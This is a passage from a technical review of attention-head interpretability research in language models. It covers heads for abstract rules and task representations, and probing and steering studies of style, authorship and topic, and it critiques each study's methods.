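1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads work out the role of each third item. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" because the tokens match. It copies the position of that item within the example, not the token itself. The vector at the second "iac" then encodes "same as the first item", which is role A. The same happens at the second "ptest".
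2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the next role. At the final "^", they attend to the third item of each complete example, find role A there, and write that the next item will also be an A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads turn the role back into a token. Also at the final "^", they attend to "ks", the A item of the incomplete example, and copy it into the prediction.

If the examples followed ABB, the symbol abstraction heads would attend from the third item to the second, and the retrieval heads would attend to "ixe". The average attention patterns of the heads the researchers identified largely matched this description.

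### Changing the role but not the answer

To find these heads, Yang, Campbell and colleagues patched the heads' outputs between prompts that differ in either the rule or the answer, but not both.

| Prompt | Examples | Incomplete example | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| Different rule | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ABB | ks |
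| Different answer | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ABA | ixe |

Suppose we copy a head's output from the different-rule prompt into the original. If the head carries the answer token, the prediction should not change, because the answer is "ks" in both prompts. If it carries the role, the prediction should move towards "ixe", because the copied role is B and "ixe" is the B item in the original's incomplete example. Copying from the different-answer prompt should move the prediction towards "ixe" if the head carries the token, and have no effect if it carries the role.

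The score for a head is the change in the difference between two logits,

$$s=\big(\ell_{\text{ixe}}-\ell_{\text{ks}}\big)_{\text{patched}}-\big(\ell_{\text{ixe}}-\ell_{\text{ks}}\big)_{\text{original}} .$$

If "ks" leads by 3 before the patch and by 1 afterwards (invented numbers), the score is 2, even though the model still answers "ks". A positive score therefore shows that a head pushes the model in the expected direction, but it doesn't show that the head changes the answer by itself.

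Relatively few heads had significant scores, and the three types appeared across the layers in the expected order. When Yang, Campbell and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to ablate almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

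They also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. If an output depends only on the role, prompts with the same role should produce similar outputs, whatever the tokens are. The table gives the correlation between the actual similarities and those expected if either only the role, or only the token, mattered.

| Heads | Only the role matters | Only the token matters |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
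| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still contain some information about the tokens, so they are not purely abstract. But linear probes trained on head outputs for one set of tokens could identify the rule for entirely different tokens, which word identity can't explain. Their accuracy was 98.6% for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads.

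### Are the roles just positions?

All the prompts have the same separators and layout, so a head could find the right item by position. The patching test rules out one version of this objection, that the head carries only format information. Patching such a head would have no effect, because the original and different-rule prompts have the same format.

But position seems to explain where some of the heads attend. Yang, Campbell and colleagues used longer rules, such as AABA and ABCB, to test whether symbolic induction heads match the preceding role or the position within an example. Position fitted better, with correlations of 0.63 for the queries and 0.73 for the keys, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding role. These heads may attend to the position in earlier examples that the next item will fill in the current one, with only the information there depending on the rule.

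Position also matters in the last stage. In "ks ^ ixe ^", neither item has been repeated yet, so only its position marks "ks" as the A item. "Role A" may therefore mean little more than "the first item of the example". Since every item is a single token, the retrieval heads could find the answer by looking three tokens back under ABA and one token back under ABB. Because the distance depends on the rule, the model must still compare the items in the earlier examples to choose between the two.

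A program that compares strings could also make this choice, so the task doesn't show that heads track more than surface statistics in the broad sense. It shows that heads can respond to relations between tokens whatever the tokens are, but it doesn't test whether they track meaning.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues also tested word pairs, where comparing strings is not enough. "Lazy" and "idle" are synonyms, while "energetic" and "idle" are antonyms, so the same answer can follow from either relation. They again found three stages in Llama-3.1 70B, but often with different heads. Symbolic induction head scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, compared with +0.54 for ABA and ABB. Thus, no single set of heads handles abstract relations in general.

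### Other models and numbers of examples

Yang, Campbell and colleagues repeated the ABA and ABB tests on 12 more models. All nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had significant heads of all three types. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. GPT-2 XL had no significant ones when the two rules were combined, but it did have symbolic induction heads, so its second stage must get its information from somewhere else. Size alone may not explain these differences, since *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn abstract templates if its training data consists of them.

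The stages also seem to exist before a model can use them reliably. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced them in three model families and found that the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, adds that patches from the induction stage still worked when the two prompts shared no tokens. This is more direct evidence than a probe gives that the heads don't just track word identity, because the model itself used the transferred information.

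### Heads that carry a task as a vector

The synonym and antonym prompts differ more in their task than in the role of any word. Some heads write a vector that represents the task in compressed form, which researchers call a function vector or task vector. Adding this vector while the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with literal induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find them, they took prompts with ten examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals, and shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the inputs. They then replaced one head's output with $\bar a$, its average over intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much more likely the correct answer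 $y$ became:

$$\text{function-vector score}=P(y\mid\text{shuffled, head}=\bar a)-P(y\mid\text{shuffled}).$$

Shuffling does not change the separators, the layout, where the answers appear or which answers appear. A head that carried only this information would add little, so format is unlikely to explain a high score.

The top 2% of function-vector heads and the top 2% of induction heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the rest. But the two scores are related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. An experiment that removes induction heads may therefore also remove heads that carry information about the task.

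Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and sparing the top 2% of induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either type had a similar effect.

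This seems to contradict the earlier view that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, but part of the disagreement is about how to measure in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

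The comparison also favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but selected induction heads by their attention on random text. Evaluating the heads on separate tasks doesn't remove this asymmetry. The results show that induction heads contribute little to these tasks when function-vector heads are left intact, but a fairer comparison would select both kinds of head by their effect on the output.

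Symbolic induction heads may also output a kind of function vector. In Llama-3.1 70B, Yang, Campbell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between heads' symbolic induction and function vector scores, but only 0.11 between their symbolic and literal induction scores. The weak correlation does not necessarily conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's percentiles. Most heads score low on both measures, so a correlation across all heads is weak evidence about the few that score highest.

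### Induction heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

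Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction first may make the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may combine induction with other functions, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But then function-vector heads without much induction should matter less, and ablating them did considerable damage. One could test the first idea by suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still form, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

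Accuracy on prompts with examples began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector scores rose. So mature function-vector heads cannot explain the early improvement, even if they matter most by the end of training.

### Heads whose outputs name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe heads whose outputs can be read as words, which is usually not possible with a function vector. They treated a head's output at the end of a prompt as if it were the final residual stream and listed the ten tokens with the highest logits. For "The capital city of Japan is", the output of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes to words such as "cities" and "towns". The outputs of other heads decode to the answer, "Tokyo".

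In this study, a head counts as a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, its top ten tokens include a word from a list describing the task. A retrieval head meets the same criterion with the correct answer in place of the task words. It only has to promote the answer, which need not appear in the prompt. The term "retrieval head" has two other meanings in the literature. In work on long documents, it means a head that attends to the token the model is copying, and in the ABA study, it means a head that finds the token that fills a predicted role.

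A head that merely copies a word from the prompt would meet this criterion on "The capital city of Japan is", which contains the words "capital" and "city". Prompts that consist only of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", avoid this problem because they never name the task. On average, the two prompt styles shared 73% of their lexical task heads across 17 tasks. Copying words from the instruction can't explain why these shared heads also qualify on examples alone.

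The researchers chose the word lists themselves, which could have biased the results. However, lists generated by three language models identified similar heads.

Yang, Li and colleagues tested whether the heads carry the same information in both styles by averaging the heads' outputs over many prompts, scaling up the averages and patching them into prompts such as "Japan:", which set no task. Averages from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though the prompts had a similar format and the tasks shared some heads, so format alone doesn't explain the result. The heads restored 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the relevant information must be elsewhere.

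Lexical task heads barely overlap with the 20 strongest function-vector heads in the same model. This fits an earlier finding by Davidson and colleagues (2025), cited by Yang, Li and colleagues, that function vectors taken from instructions come mostly from different heads than those taken from examples. Models seem to represent a task in more than one way, and only some of these representations appear with both instructions and examples.

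### Do the task heads guide the answer heads?

Yang, Li and colleagues propose that lexical task heads guide what retrieval heads extract. For example, "Japan" is associated with Tokyo, the Japanese language and kimonos, and the "city" signal from the lexical task heads would select Tokyo. When they strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads promoted the correct answer, and those heads raised its logit by more. This is causal evidence that lexical task heads influence retrieval heads, though it doesn't show whether the influence is direct or passes through MLPs.

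It also can't apply to every lexical task head. One of the heads listed for translation into French is in layer 31, the model's last layer, so no later attention head can read its output. That head can only affect the prediction directly or through the final MLP.

The effect also depends on the strength of the intervention. In one test, researchers activated "Python" heads while the model was writing JavaScript. At a scaling factor of 1, the model continued in JavaScript. At 6, it switched to Python, and at 10 it repeated the word "Python". With a moderate factor, it produced Python in 90% of cases. The heads can clearly steer the model when amplified, but the test does not measure how much they contribute at their normal strength.

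### Why some wordings work better than others

Models often succeed at a task when it is worded one way and fail when it is worded another. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms varied by a factor of four between prompts that asked about the same words. Yang, Li and colleagues found that successful prompts tend to activate more lexical task heads, and to activate them more strongly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, this activity also rose with accuracy as they added examples. Scaling up the heads' outputs corrected the model's answers to some of the prompts that had failed. A weak task signal therefore seems to cause some failures, but not all.

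Other failures may come from competing tasks. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model named a country instead of a company, because the second example fits both "product and producer" and "product and country". Compared with unambiguous prompts, prompts like this activated the heads for producers less and the heads for countries more.

In a similar test, the model had to choose a number from a pair. With the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, it chose the even number 94% of the time. When the second example was [4, 3] → 4, it never chose the even number. But the second set of examples fits "choose the first number" just as well as "choose the even number", so the model's answers are wrong only under the rule the researchers intended.

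This test also shows that the labels can be uncertain. The supposed "even number" heads decode to words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which could equally describe a list of two numbers. The "first number" heads are clearer because they decode to words such as "first" and "beginning".

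## Do heads encode style, authorship or topic?

The output of a "first number" head decodes to words such as "first", but no single word names a writing style. When a model writes like Shakespeare, some heads will promote "thou" and "doth", but we can't tell from those words whether a head tracks the style or only the words themselves. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for style by training probes on heads' outputs.

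The claim that a head encodes formality can mean that a probe can tell formal from informal text using the head's output, that the output changes with formality and little else, or that the model uses the output to control how formal its writing is. A head that copies the previous token lets a probe detect formality when that token is "hereby", but the head isn't selective for formality, because it copies every other token in the same way. Testing for selectivity requires texts that differ in formality but match in everything else, while finding out whether the model uses the output requires intervening on the head.

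### Choosing style heads with a probe

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, developed DRESS, a method that makes a chatbot answer in the style of Shakespeare's plays or of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel. For each style, they collected two answers to each of about 4,000 questions, one in the target style and one in ordinary modern language. Around half of the target-style answers came from the literary works, and GPT-4 rewrote those in modern language. For the rest, GPT-4 rewrote ordinary chatbot answers in the target style.

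They then ran Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an Alibaba model with 1,600 heads, on every question and answer and recorded each head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell the two styles apart and measured its accuracy on held-out answers. They kept the 64 heads with the highest accuracy. In every layer, some but not all heads had high accuracy.

To edit a selected head, they took the difference between its outputs for the two answers in each pair and found the 16 directions $v_i$ that account for most of these differences. While the model writes, DRESS adds these directions to the head's output $u$:

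$$\tilde u=u+\sum_{i=1}^{16}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=3\,(1+\gamma_i)\,\beta_i .$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the average difference between the two styles along $v_i$. The factor $\gamma_i$ lies between −1 and 1 and increases the edit when the current output is far from the target style in that direction. If $\beta_i$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_i$ is 0.2, the head's output moves by 1.8 along $v_i$.

A separate classifier labeled each answer as in the target style or not. The overall score in the table is the share of answers labeled as in the target style, multiplied by a measure of preserved meaning and a measure of fluency.

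| Method | Shakespeare: in style | Shakespeare: overall | *Red Chamber*: in style | *Red Chamber*: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 98.0% | 25.9 | 93.0% | 22.7 |
| One direction in each of six whole layers | 94.5% | 23.9 | 77.5% | 15.5 |
| One direction in each of 64 selected heads | 99.5% | 25.5 | 84.7% | 21.8 |
| DRESS | 99.5% | 28.9 | 97.0% | 29.1 |

DRESS is clearly effective at changing a model's style, but it is less clear that the selected heads are special. Editing whole layers, without selecting heads, put 94.5% of answers in Shakespeare's style. Ma and colleagues also found that DRESS performed about equally well when they edited more heads. They did not compare the 64 selected heads with 64 random ones, which would have shown how much the selection contributes.

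The experiment also adds a style signal that was not already in the heads. This shows that the model responds to such a signal there, but not that it normally relies on these heads for style. One could test that by removing the heads and asking the model to write like Shakespeare.

Ma and colleagues checked the 16 directions they had kept by projecting one head's outputs onto the strongest two and onto the 17th and 18th. The two styles separated along the strongest two and almost coincided along the other two. But they had chosen the 16 because the paired answers differed most along them, so this result is almost guaranteed and would look the same if the answers differed only in spelling.

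### Were the pairs matched?

DRESS assumes that the two answers in a pair differ only in style. Ma and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to preserve the meaning, but they describe no attempt to match length, punctuation or vocabulary. In one example, an answer from *King Lear* ends "nature disclaimes in thee: a Taylor made thee", and the modern version ends "a tailor must have created you".

Vocabulary and spelling are a bigger problem than length in that pair. The full answers have 19 and 20 words, though in another pair the Shakespearean answer has 57 and the modern one 49. At least seven of the 19 words in the *King Lear* answer have a form that a modern writer would not use, such as "haue", "Rascall" and "thee". A head with equal attention weights can measure the share of such forms, just as it can measure punctuation density. The share is 7/19, or 0.37, for the original and 0 for the modern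 version, so a probe could separate the two styles perfectly from this number alone.

The probe also reads the head's output at the last token, and the last words in this pair are "thee" and "you", so even a head that attends only one or two tokens back could pass the test.

Two other findings are consistent with a surface explanation. Style was readable in the earliest layers, where heads have little information besides token identity and position. DRESS also needed very little data: with 1% of the *Red Chamber* training set, or about 40 examples, the classifier still labeled 96.5% of answers as in style. We would expect both findings if the contrast is visible in nearly every phrase, although a deeper difference in style could also be easy to learn.

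Probe accuracy on these pairs therefore cannot distinguish a head that tracks Shakespeare's style from one that detects the word "thee". The classifier that scored the answers has the same weakness, because Ma and colleagues trained it on the same contrast. The 64 heads may still track more than spelling and vocabulary.

Matching texts on more properties is hard. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) used a language model to generate pairs of news headlines with the same content in different styles, and pairs with the same style and different content. The "style" learned from 20,000 headlines was mostly grammatical structure, because the model, when told to preserve style, had mainly preserved sentence structure. A paired design therefore isolates whatever the rewriting changed or preserved, which may be much narrower than style. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark of how well text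 embeddings capture style, controls for topic where possible but keeps each text at its natural length, so at least one surface statistic still varies.

### Heads that carry both style and truthfulness

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, report that steering a model towards a style can make its answers less truthful. They used the same model and style pairs as Ma and colleagues. For truthfulness, they paired true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They trained probes for each property and found that some heads were among the most accurate for both. They attribute the loss of truthfulness to this overlap.

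In each head, they calculated the average difference between stylised and ordinary answers, and between truthful and untruthful ones. The directions of these two differences were more closely aligned, or more closely opposed, in the shared heads than in other heads. They reported this result as statistically significant, with $t=2.71$ and a p-value of 0.0011. A $t$ of 2.71 cannot give a two-sided p-value below about 0.007, though the result may well be significant anyway.

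Shen and colleagues also found that style directions in one head were nearly perpendicular to truthfulness directions in another. This is weak evidence about what the heads encode, because the directions would look nearly perpendicular in any case. Each head's output has its own 128 coordinates before $W_O$ maps it into the residual stream, so coordinate 5 of one head does not correspond to coordinate 5 of another.

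Their method, StyliTruth, adds both style and truthfulness directions to the selected heads. In the shared heads, it first removes the part of the truthfulness directions that overlaps with style. Every truthfulness score in their main comparison is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests that they tested 72 questions. If so, DRESS gave truthful and informative answers to 24 questions in Shakespeare's style and StyliTruth to 28, a difference too small to mean much. In the *Red Chamber* style, DRESS gave 22 such answers and StyliTruth gave 36. StyliTruth gave only 23 without the separation step, so interference between the two edits seems to be a problem in the Chinese test.

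The overlap could arise without any link between style and truth. Some heads may gather so much information about an answer at its last token that probes for almost any property do well on them. Probes for an unrelated property, such as whether the answer mentions a number, could test this. The size of the overlap also matters, because two random sets of 64 heads out of 1,600 would share two or three on average.

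Shen and colleagues describe the true and false answers as sharing style, logic and length, but say only that the style pairs share the same meaning. The true and false answers may still differ in wording, because correcting a misconception often means denying something. If so, the shared heads might be responding to particular words, such as "nay" in the style pairs and "not" in the true answers.

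### Readable everywhere, used at different depths

Authorship is narrower than style, and researchers can check it against the name on the text. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether the same team of researchers wrote two passages from scholarly papers. The models they trained all started from the encoder ModernBERT-base, used the same data and loss, and differed only in how they compared two passages.

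One model averages the vectors of all tokens in a passage and compares the two averages. Another, called late interaction, compares individual tokens. If $h^a_i$ and $h^p_j$ are the token vectors of passages $a$ and $p$, its score is

$$s(a,p)=\sum_i \max_j \cos\!\big(h^a_i,\,h^p_j\big).$$

Each token in the first passage is matched with the most similar token in the second. A third model does the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens. Kulumba and colleagues included E5, an encoder not trained on authorship, for comparison.

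The researchers trained linear probes at every layer to predict measures such as word length, punctuation density, type-token ratio and the frequency of particular function words. The table compares each model's best probe results with its Recall@20, the share of matching passages it placed among its top 20 results.

| Comparison method | Recall@20 | Word length, best $R^2$ | Frequency of "the", best $R^2$ |
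|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.121 | 0.575 | 0.496 |
| Individual tokens | 0.485 | 0.580 | 0.496 |
| Pairs of tokens | 0.497 | 0.579 | 0.496 |
| E5, not trained on authorship | 0.167 | 0.576 | 0.496 |

The probes found almost the same information at the same layers in every model, even though some models were four times as good at finding the right authors, so the probe results alone could not identify the best model. Training on authorship did not make these measures easier to recover, since the probes recovered them equally well from E5.

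However, the probes use an average over all tokens, so they could miss information that late interaction keeps in individual tokens. Kulumba and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the style measures they tested and do not claim that the encoders' vectors are equivalent.

To find where each model uses the authorship signal, Kulumba and colleagues took 148 sets of three passages: one to search with, one by the same authors and one by different authors. While the model processed the passage by different authors, they replaced its vectors at one layer with those from the passage by the same authors, then measured how often the model ranked the passages correctly. This share first exceeded 75% at layer 10 for the model that averages tokens and at layer 16 for the late-interaction model. They attribute the difference to how the models learn. In their explanation, a model that compares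 averages has to arrange its vectors so that the signal survives averaging, while a late-interaction model can keep refining individual tokens until the last layers.

The patching result is hard to interpret as described. In a transformer, the vectors at one layer determine everything that later layers compute. If the patch replaced the vectors at every position, the model should have behaved as if reading the other passage, and the ranking should have recovered at any layer. Patches in early layers had little effect, so the patch must have replaced less than the description suggests. The difference between the models may still be real, but the layer numbers depend on exactly what the patch replaced.

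The passages were each about 130 tokens long, and in most comparisons they came from the same academic field. But Kulumba and colleagues did not match them on punctuation or function words, which may be much of what identifies the authors.

This study examines layers rather than heads, so it does not show that any head tracks authorship. Kulumba and colleagues mention tracing the signal through individual heads as a possible next step. The study is still indirectly relevant to heads. If whole models can perform so differently when the information is equally readable in them, high probe accuracy in a head is weak evidence that the model uses that information.

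*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a similar gap at the level of heads, though for concepts instead of style. Removing 130 heads whose activity best fitted a template for repetition made the model answer fewer questions correctly, but later heads still represented the same concept in similar ways across two question formats. Removing random heads damaged this representation more. A probe on the later heads might therefore have found the concept intact even though the model had become worse at the task.

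### Attention to rare words and author tags

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, trained models to name the author or genre of single sentences from novels, each 20 to 50 words long. There were 27 authors and five genres. The two largest models reached over 50% accuracy on authors and over 70% on genres.

They then examined one of these models, Flan-T5 XL, which has an encoder for the sentence and a decoder for the answer. They measured the attention from the tokens of the author's name to each word in the sentence, without analysing heads separately. Rare or unusual words received the highest average attention, while the most frequent words received the most in total.

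Both rankings partly reflect how often words occur. In an invented example, "scrivener" occurs once with a weight of 0.1, and "the" occurs 500 times with a weight of 0.01 each time. "Scrivener" has the higher average, but "the" has the higher total, at 5 compared with 0.1. Averages for rare words also come from very few cases, so some will be high by chance. Attention to rare words may have nothing to do with style, since Voita and colleagues found heads that attend to them in translation models. Hicke and Mimno found the raw rankings hard to interpret and went on to compare the attention words receive across authors.

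Their experiments with altered text are more informative. When they shuffled the words in each sentence, Flan-T5 XL became less accurate than a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies. Shuffling doesn't change word counts, so the model must rely on something those counts leave out. Removing punctuation or capital letters slightly reduced accuracy at identifying authors but hardly affected it for genres. Masking common function words also reduced accuracy, but masking the same number of random words reduced it at least as much. This is evidence that a model can use more than word frequencies to recognise style, though it doesn't show which heads are involved, or whether the model uses anything more abstract than common sequences of words.

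A model can also recognise an author by remembering the text. Before any training on the task, Llama-3 8B could name the author of 33% of the excerpts, and of 88% of those by Dickens. A head in Llama-3 8B that seems to respond to Dickens's style might instead be responding to sentences the model has seen before. Flan-T5 XL named the author of only one excerpt before this training, so it is a better model for studying style.

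*Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues, 2025) examines attention while a model writes. Rezaei and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on sentences by five novelists, with a short tag at the start of each sentence to identify its author. In layer 20, later tokens gave the Dickens tag 26% of their attention, 4.6 times what it would receive if attention were spread evenly. They conclude that the model keeps referring back to the tag to maintain the style.

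However, the tag is at the start of the text, where attention sinks form, so the deeper layers might attend to it just as much if it meant nothing. A separate gradient analysis supports this concern, because the first symbol of the tag had almost no influence on the words the model wrote. The rest of the tag did influence them, so the model uses the tag, but the amount of attention the tag receives is poor evidence of this. Putting a meaningless symbol before the tag would help show whether the layers attend to the tag for its meaning or its position. The measurements are also averages for whole layers, so they do not identify any heads.

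Rezaei and colleagues judged the generated sentences with a classifier that identified the right author for 87% of real sentences. It relied heavily on characters' names, such as "Oliver" for Dickens and "Huck" for Twain. The researchers acknowledge that these names could overshadow syntax and rhythm. Much of what the classifier measures as style is therefore closer to the content of particular books.

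### Topic "heads" that are slices of the output

Topic is hard to separate from word identity. For instance, Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in texts about cars, but it needs only a list of token pairs.

In *A Deep Dive into Multi-Head Attention and Multi-Aspect Embedding*, Teimouri, Kanerva and Ginter (2025) looked for topic heads in SFR, a Mistral-based model that turns documents into vectors for search. GPT-4o sorted 4,000 web documents into 25 topics, and the researchers compared how 32 parts of SFR's vectors responded to 960 documents on eight of these topics. They made this comparison directly after the heads, after the output matrix $W_O$, and in SFR's final output.

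Teimouri and colleagues got their clearest results from the final output. They divided its 4,096 entries into 32 slices of 128 and treated each slice as a head. Slice 10 responded only to documents about politics and international conflict, while slice 12 responded to all documents. They conclude that heads specialise and that some align with particular topics.

But these slices are not attention heads. If $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the output matrix that applies to it, the attention layer writes

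$$o=\sum_{h=1}^{32} W_O^{(h)} z_h .$$

Slice 10 contains entries 1,153 to 1,280 of the output, and all 32 heads contribute to each of these entries. The residual stream then adds the outputs of earlier layers, and the last MLP adds its own. Slice 10 therefore has no closer connection to head 10 than to any other head. Teimouri and colleagues acknowledge that these steps may break the link between slices and heads, but they still interpret the slices as heads.

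The outputs taken directly after the heads, which are the relevant evidence, showed no clear signal for any topic. Heads mostly behaved alike in groups of four, which is unsurprising because each group shares its keys and values. Teimouri and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell which head or slice a vector came from, and it was right 96% of the time at the first stage and almost always at the later ones. The parts of the vector therefore differ from each other, but not necessarily in topic. Taken at face value, the study found no topic heads in the layer it examined, though a weak signal could easily fail to show up in its heatmaps.

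### Heads that promote words from one topic

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Head Pursuit*. They gave Mistral-7B trivia questions and averaged each head's output over the tokens of each question. For each head, an algorithm searched for a small set of vocabulary vectors whose combinations best reproduce these averages. It added one vector at a time, choosing the one that best matched what was still unexplained across all the questions. For one head in layer 18, the first five vectors chosen were those for "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". Other heads produced lists of nationalities, months or numbers.

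To find the heads for a topic, Basile and colleagues restricted the vocabulary to words from that topic and ranked heads by how much of their output these words could explain. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads chosen for country names, fewer than 1% of the model's heads, noticeably reduced its score on questions with a country as the answer. The score on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. When they instead chose heads by the average logit of country names, scores on both kinds of question fell equally.

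In a similar experiment with offensive language, reversing 32 heads reduced the number of toxic continuations by 34% on one set of prompts and by 51% on another. It also made offensive words rarer even if they were not on the list used to select the heads.

This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the intervention affects one topic more than others and includes a random control, but it doesn't show that a head tracks a topic. Basile and colleagues selected heads by the words they promote, not by the texts they respond to. A head that promotes country names might do so in answer to any "where" question, whether about football or war. Reversing a country head also does more than remove its contribution. It pushes the model away from country names, so the drop in score overstates how much the model normally depends on the head.

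A head can also appear to perform a general function when it is tied to a particular topic. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick identified a head that did not generalise well to a dataset with more subjects, and later found that their heads were closely tied to geography. Researchers who test a head on only one subject would miss this limit.

### An experiment that could isolate a style head

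None of these studies isolates a head that tracks style when surface statistics are held fixed, and apparently no other published study does. An easy first step would be to repeat the DRESS probes on Shakespeare with the spelling modernized and words such as "thee" and "doth" replaced. If the ranking of heads changed completely, the original probes were probably detecting old word forms.

A stricter test needs pairs of sentences with identical surface statistics. "The captain wrote that never had she seen such a storm" and "The captain wrote that she had never seen such a storm" contain the same words, so their length, word frequencies, punctuation and type-token ratio are the same, but the first sounds more literary. A probe could still learn the pattern "never had she", so the test should also include other constructions, such as "and down came the rain" compared with "and the rain came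 down". Both examples depend on unusual word order, and the headline study shows how easily a difference in grammar can be mistaken for one in style. Some pairs should therefore differ in another way, such as by replacing a literal phrase with a metaphor of the same length and average word frequency.

To check that a head responds selectively, a researcher would write about several topics in each style. The invented numbers below show what a good candidate's average responses might be.

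| | Storm at sea | Court hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Literary | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The head's response changes by 0.40 when the style changes and by 0.04 when the topic changes. If the head responded to words about the sea instead, its response would differ a lot between the columns and hardly at all between the rows.

The last step is to test whether the model uses the head for style. One would copy the head's output from the literary version of a text into the plain version and let the model continue. If it does, the continuation should become more literary but still be about the storm, and the effect should be larger than with random heads from the same layer. Since several heads may do the same job, the test should also copy the outputs of groups of heads. The results should be judged by human readers or by a classifier that can distinguish the styles in pairs with identical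 counts, because one trained on Shakespeare might just reward archaic words.

Holding all the counts fixed also removes part of what we normally call style. Sentence length is one example, since a head that measured it could help a model imitate a terse writer. If the probes failed on matched pairs, the model might still handle style well, but we would lose the evidence that its heads track anything beyond the surface signs of style. If the probes succeeded on new constructions but patching had no effect, we could read style from those heads but would have no evidence that the model uses them for style.

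## Does a single head have a single function?

A head that passed all of these tests for style might still do several other things, because the tests cover only sentences written to vary in style. Names such as "induction head" have the same weakness, because researchers usually choose them while looking for a particular behaviour, and most of the text a model processes doesn't involve that behaviour.

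### A label that fits a quarter of the cases

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, labelled all 16 heads of a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. For each head, they replaced its output with its average and picked, from 100,000 training texts, the 1,000 tokens whose prediction worsened most. A program then checked each token for four kinds of pattern in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. The patterns were induction, closing a bracket or a similar pair (such as "neither … nor"), skip-grams from a preset list, and word sequences that occurred at least twice.

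Each head was named after its most common pattern, even if that pattern covered a minority of the tokens. For example, a head with 30% bracket patterns, 10% skip-grams, 20% word sequences and 40% unexplained tokens would be called a bracket head. Three heads received that label, but the share of tokens in which the program had found bracket patterns varied widely among them: 98%, 43.2% and 23.4%.

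Wang and colleagues read the third head's unexplained tokens and found that many were closing quotation marks that the program had misclassified, or text in capitals between runs of spaces. Most of the others seemed to involve skip-grams. For the second head, the program had already attributed another 32.6% of tokens to skip-grams. Almost all the tokens for every head fitted some pattern, in some cases only after this manual check. But a person who already knows the label can easily find more cases that fit it, and the 1,000 tokens cover only the cases where a head matters most.

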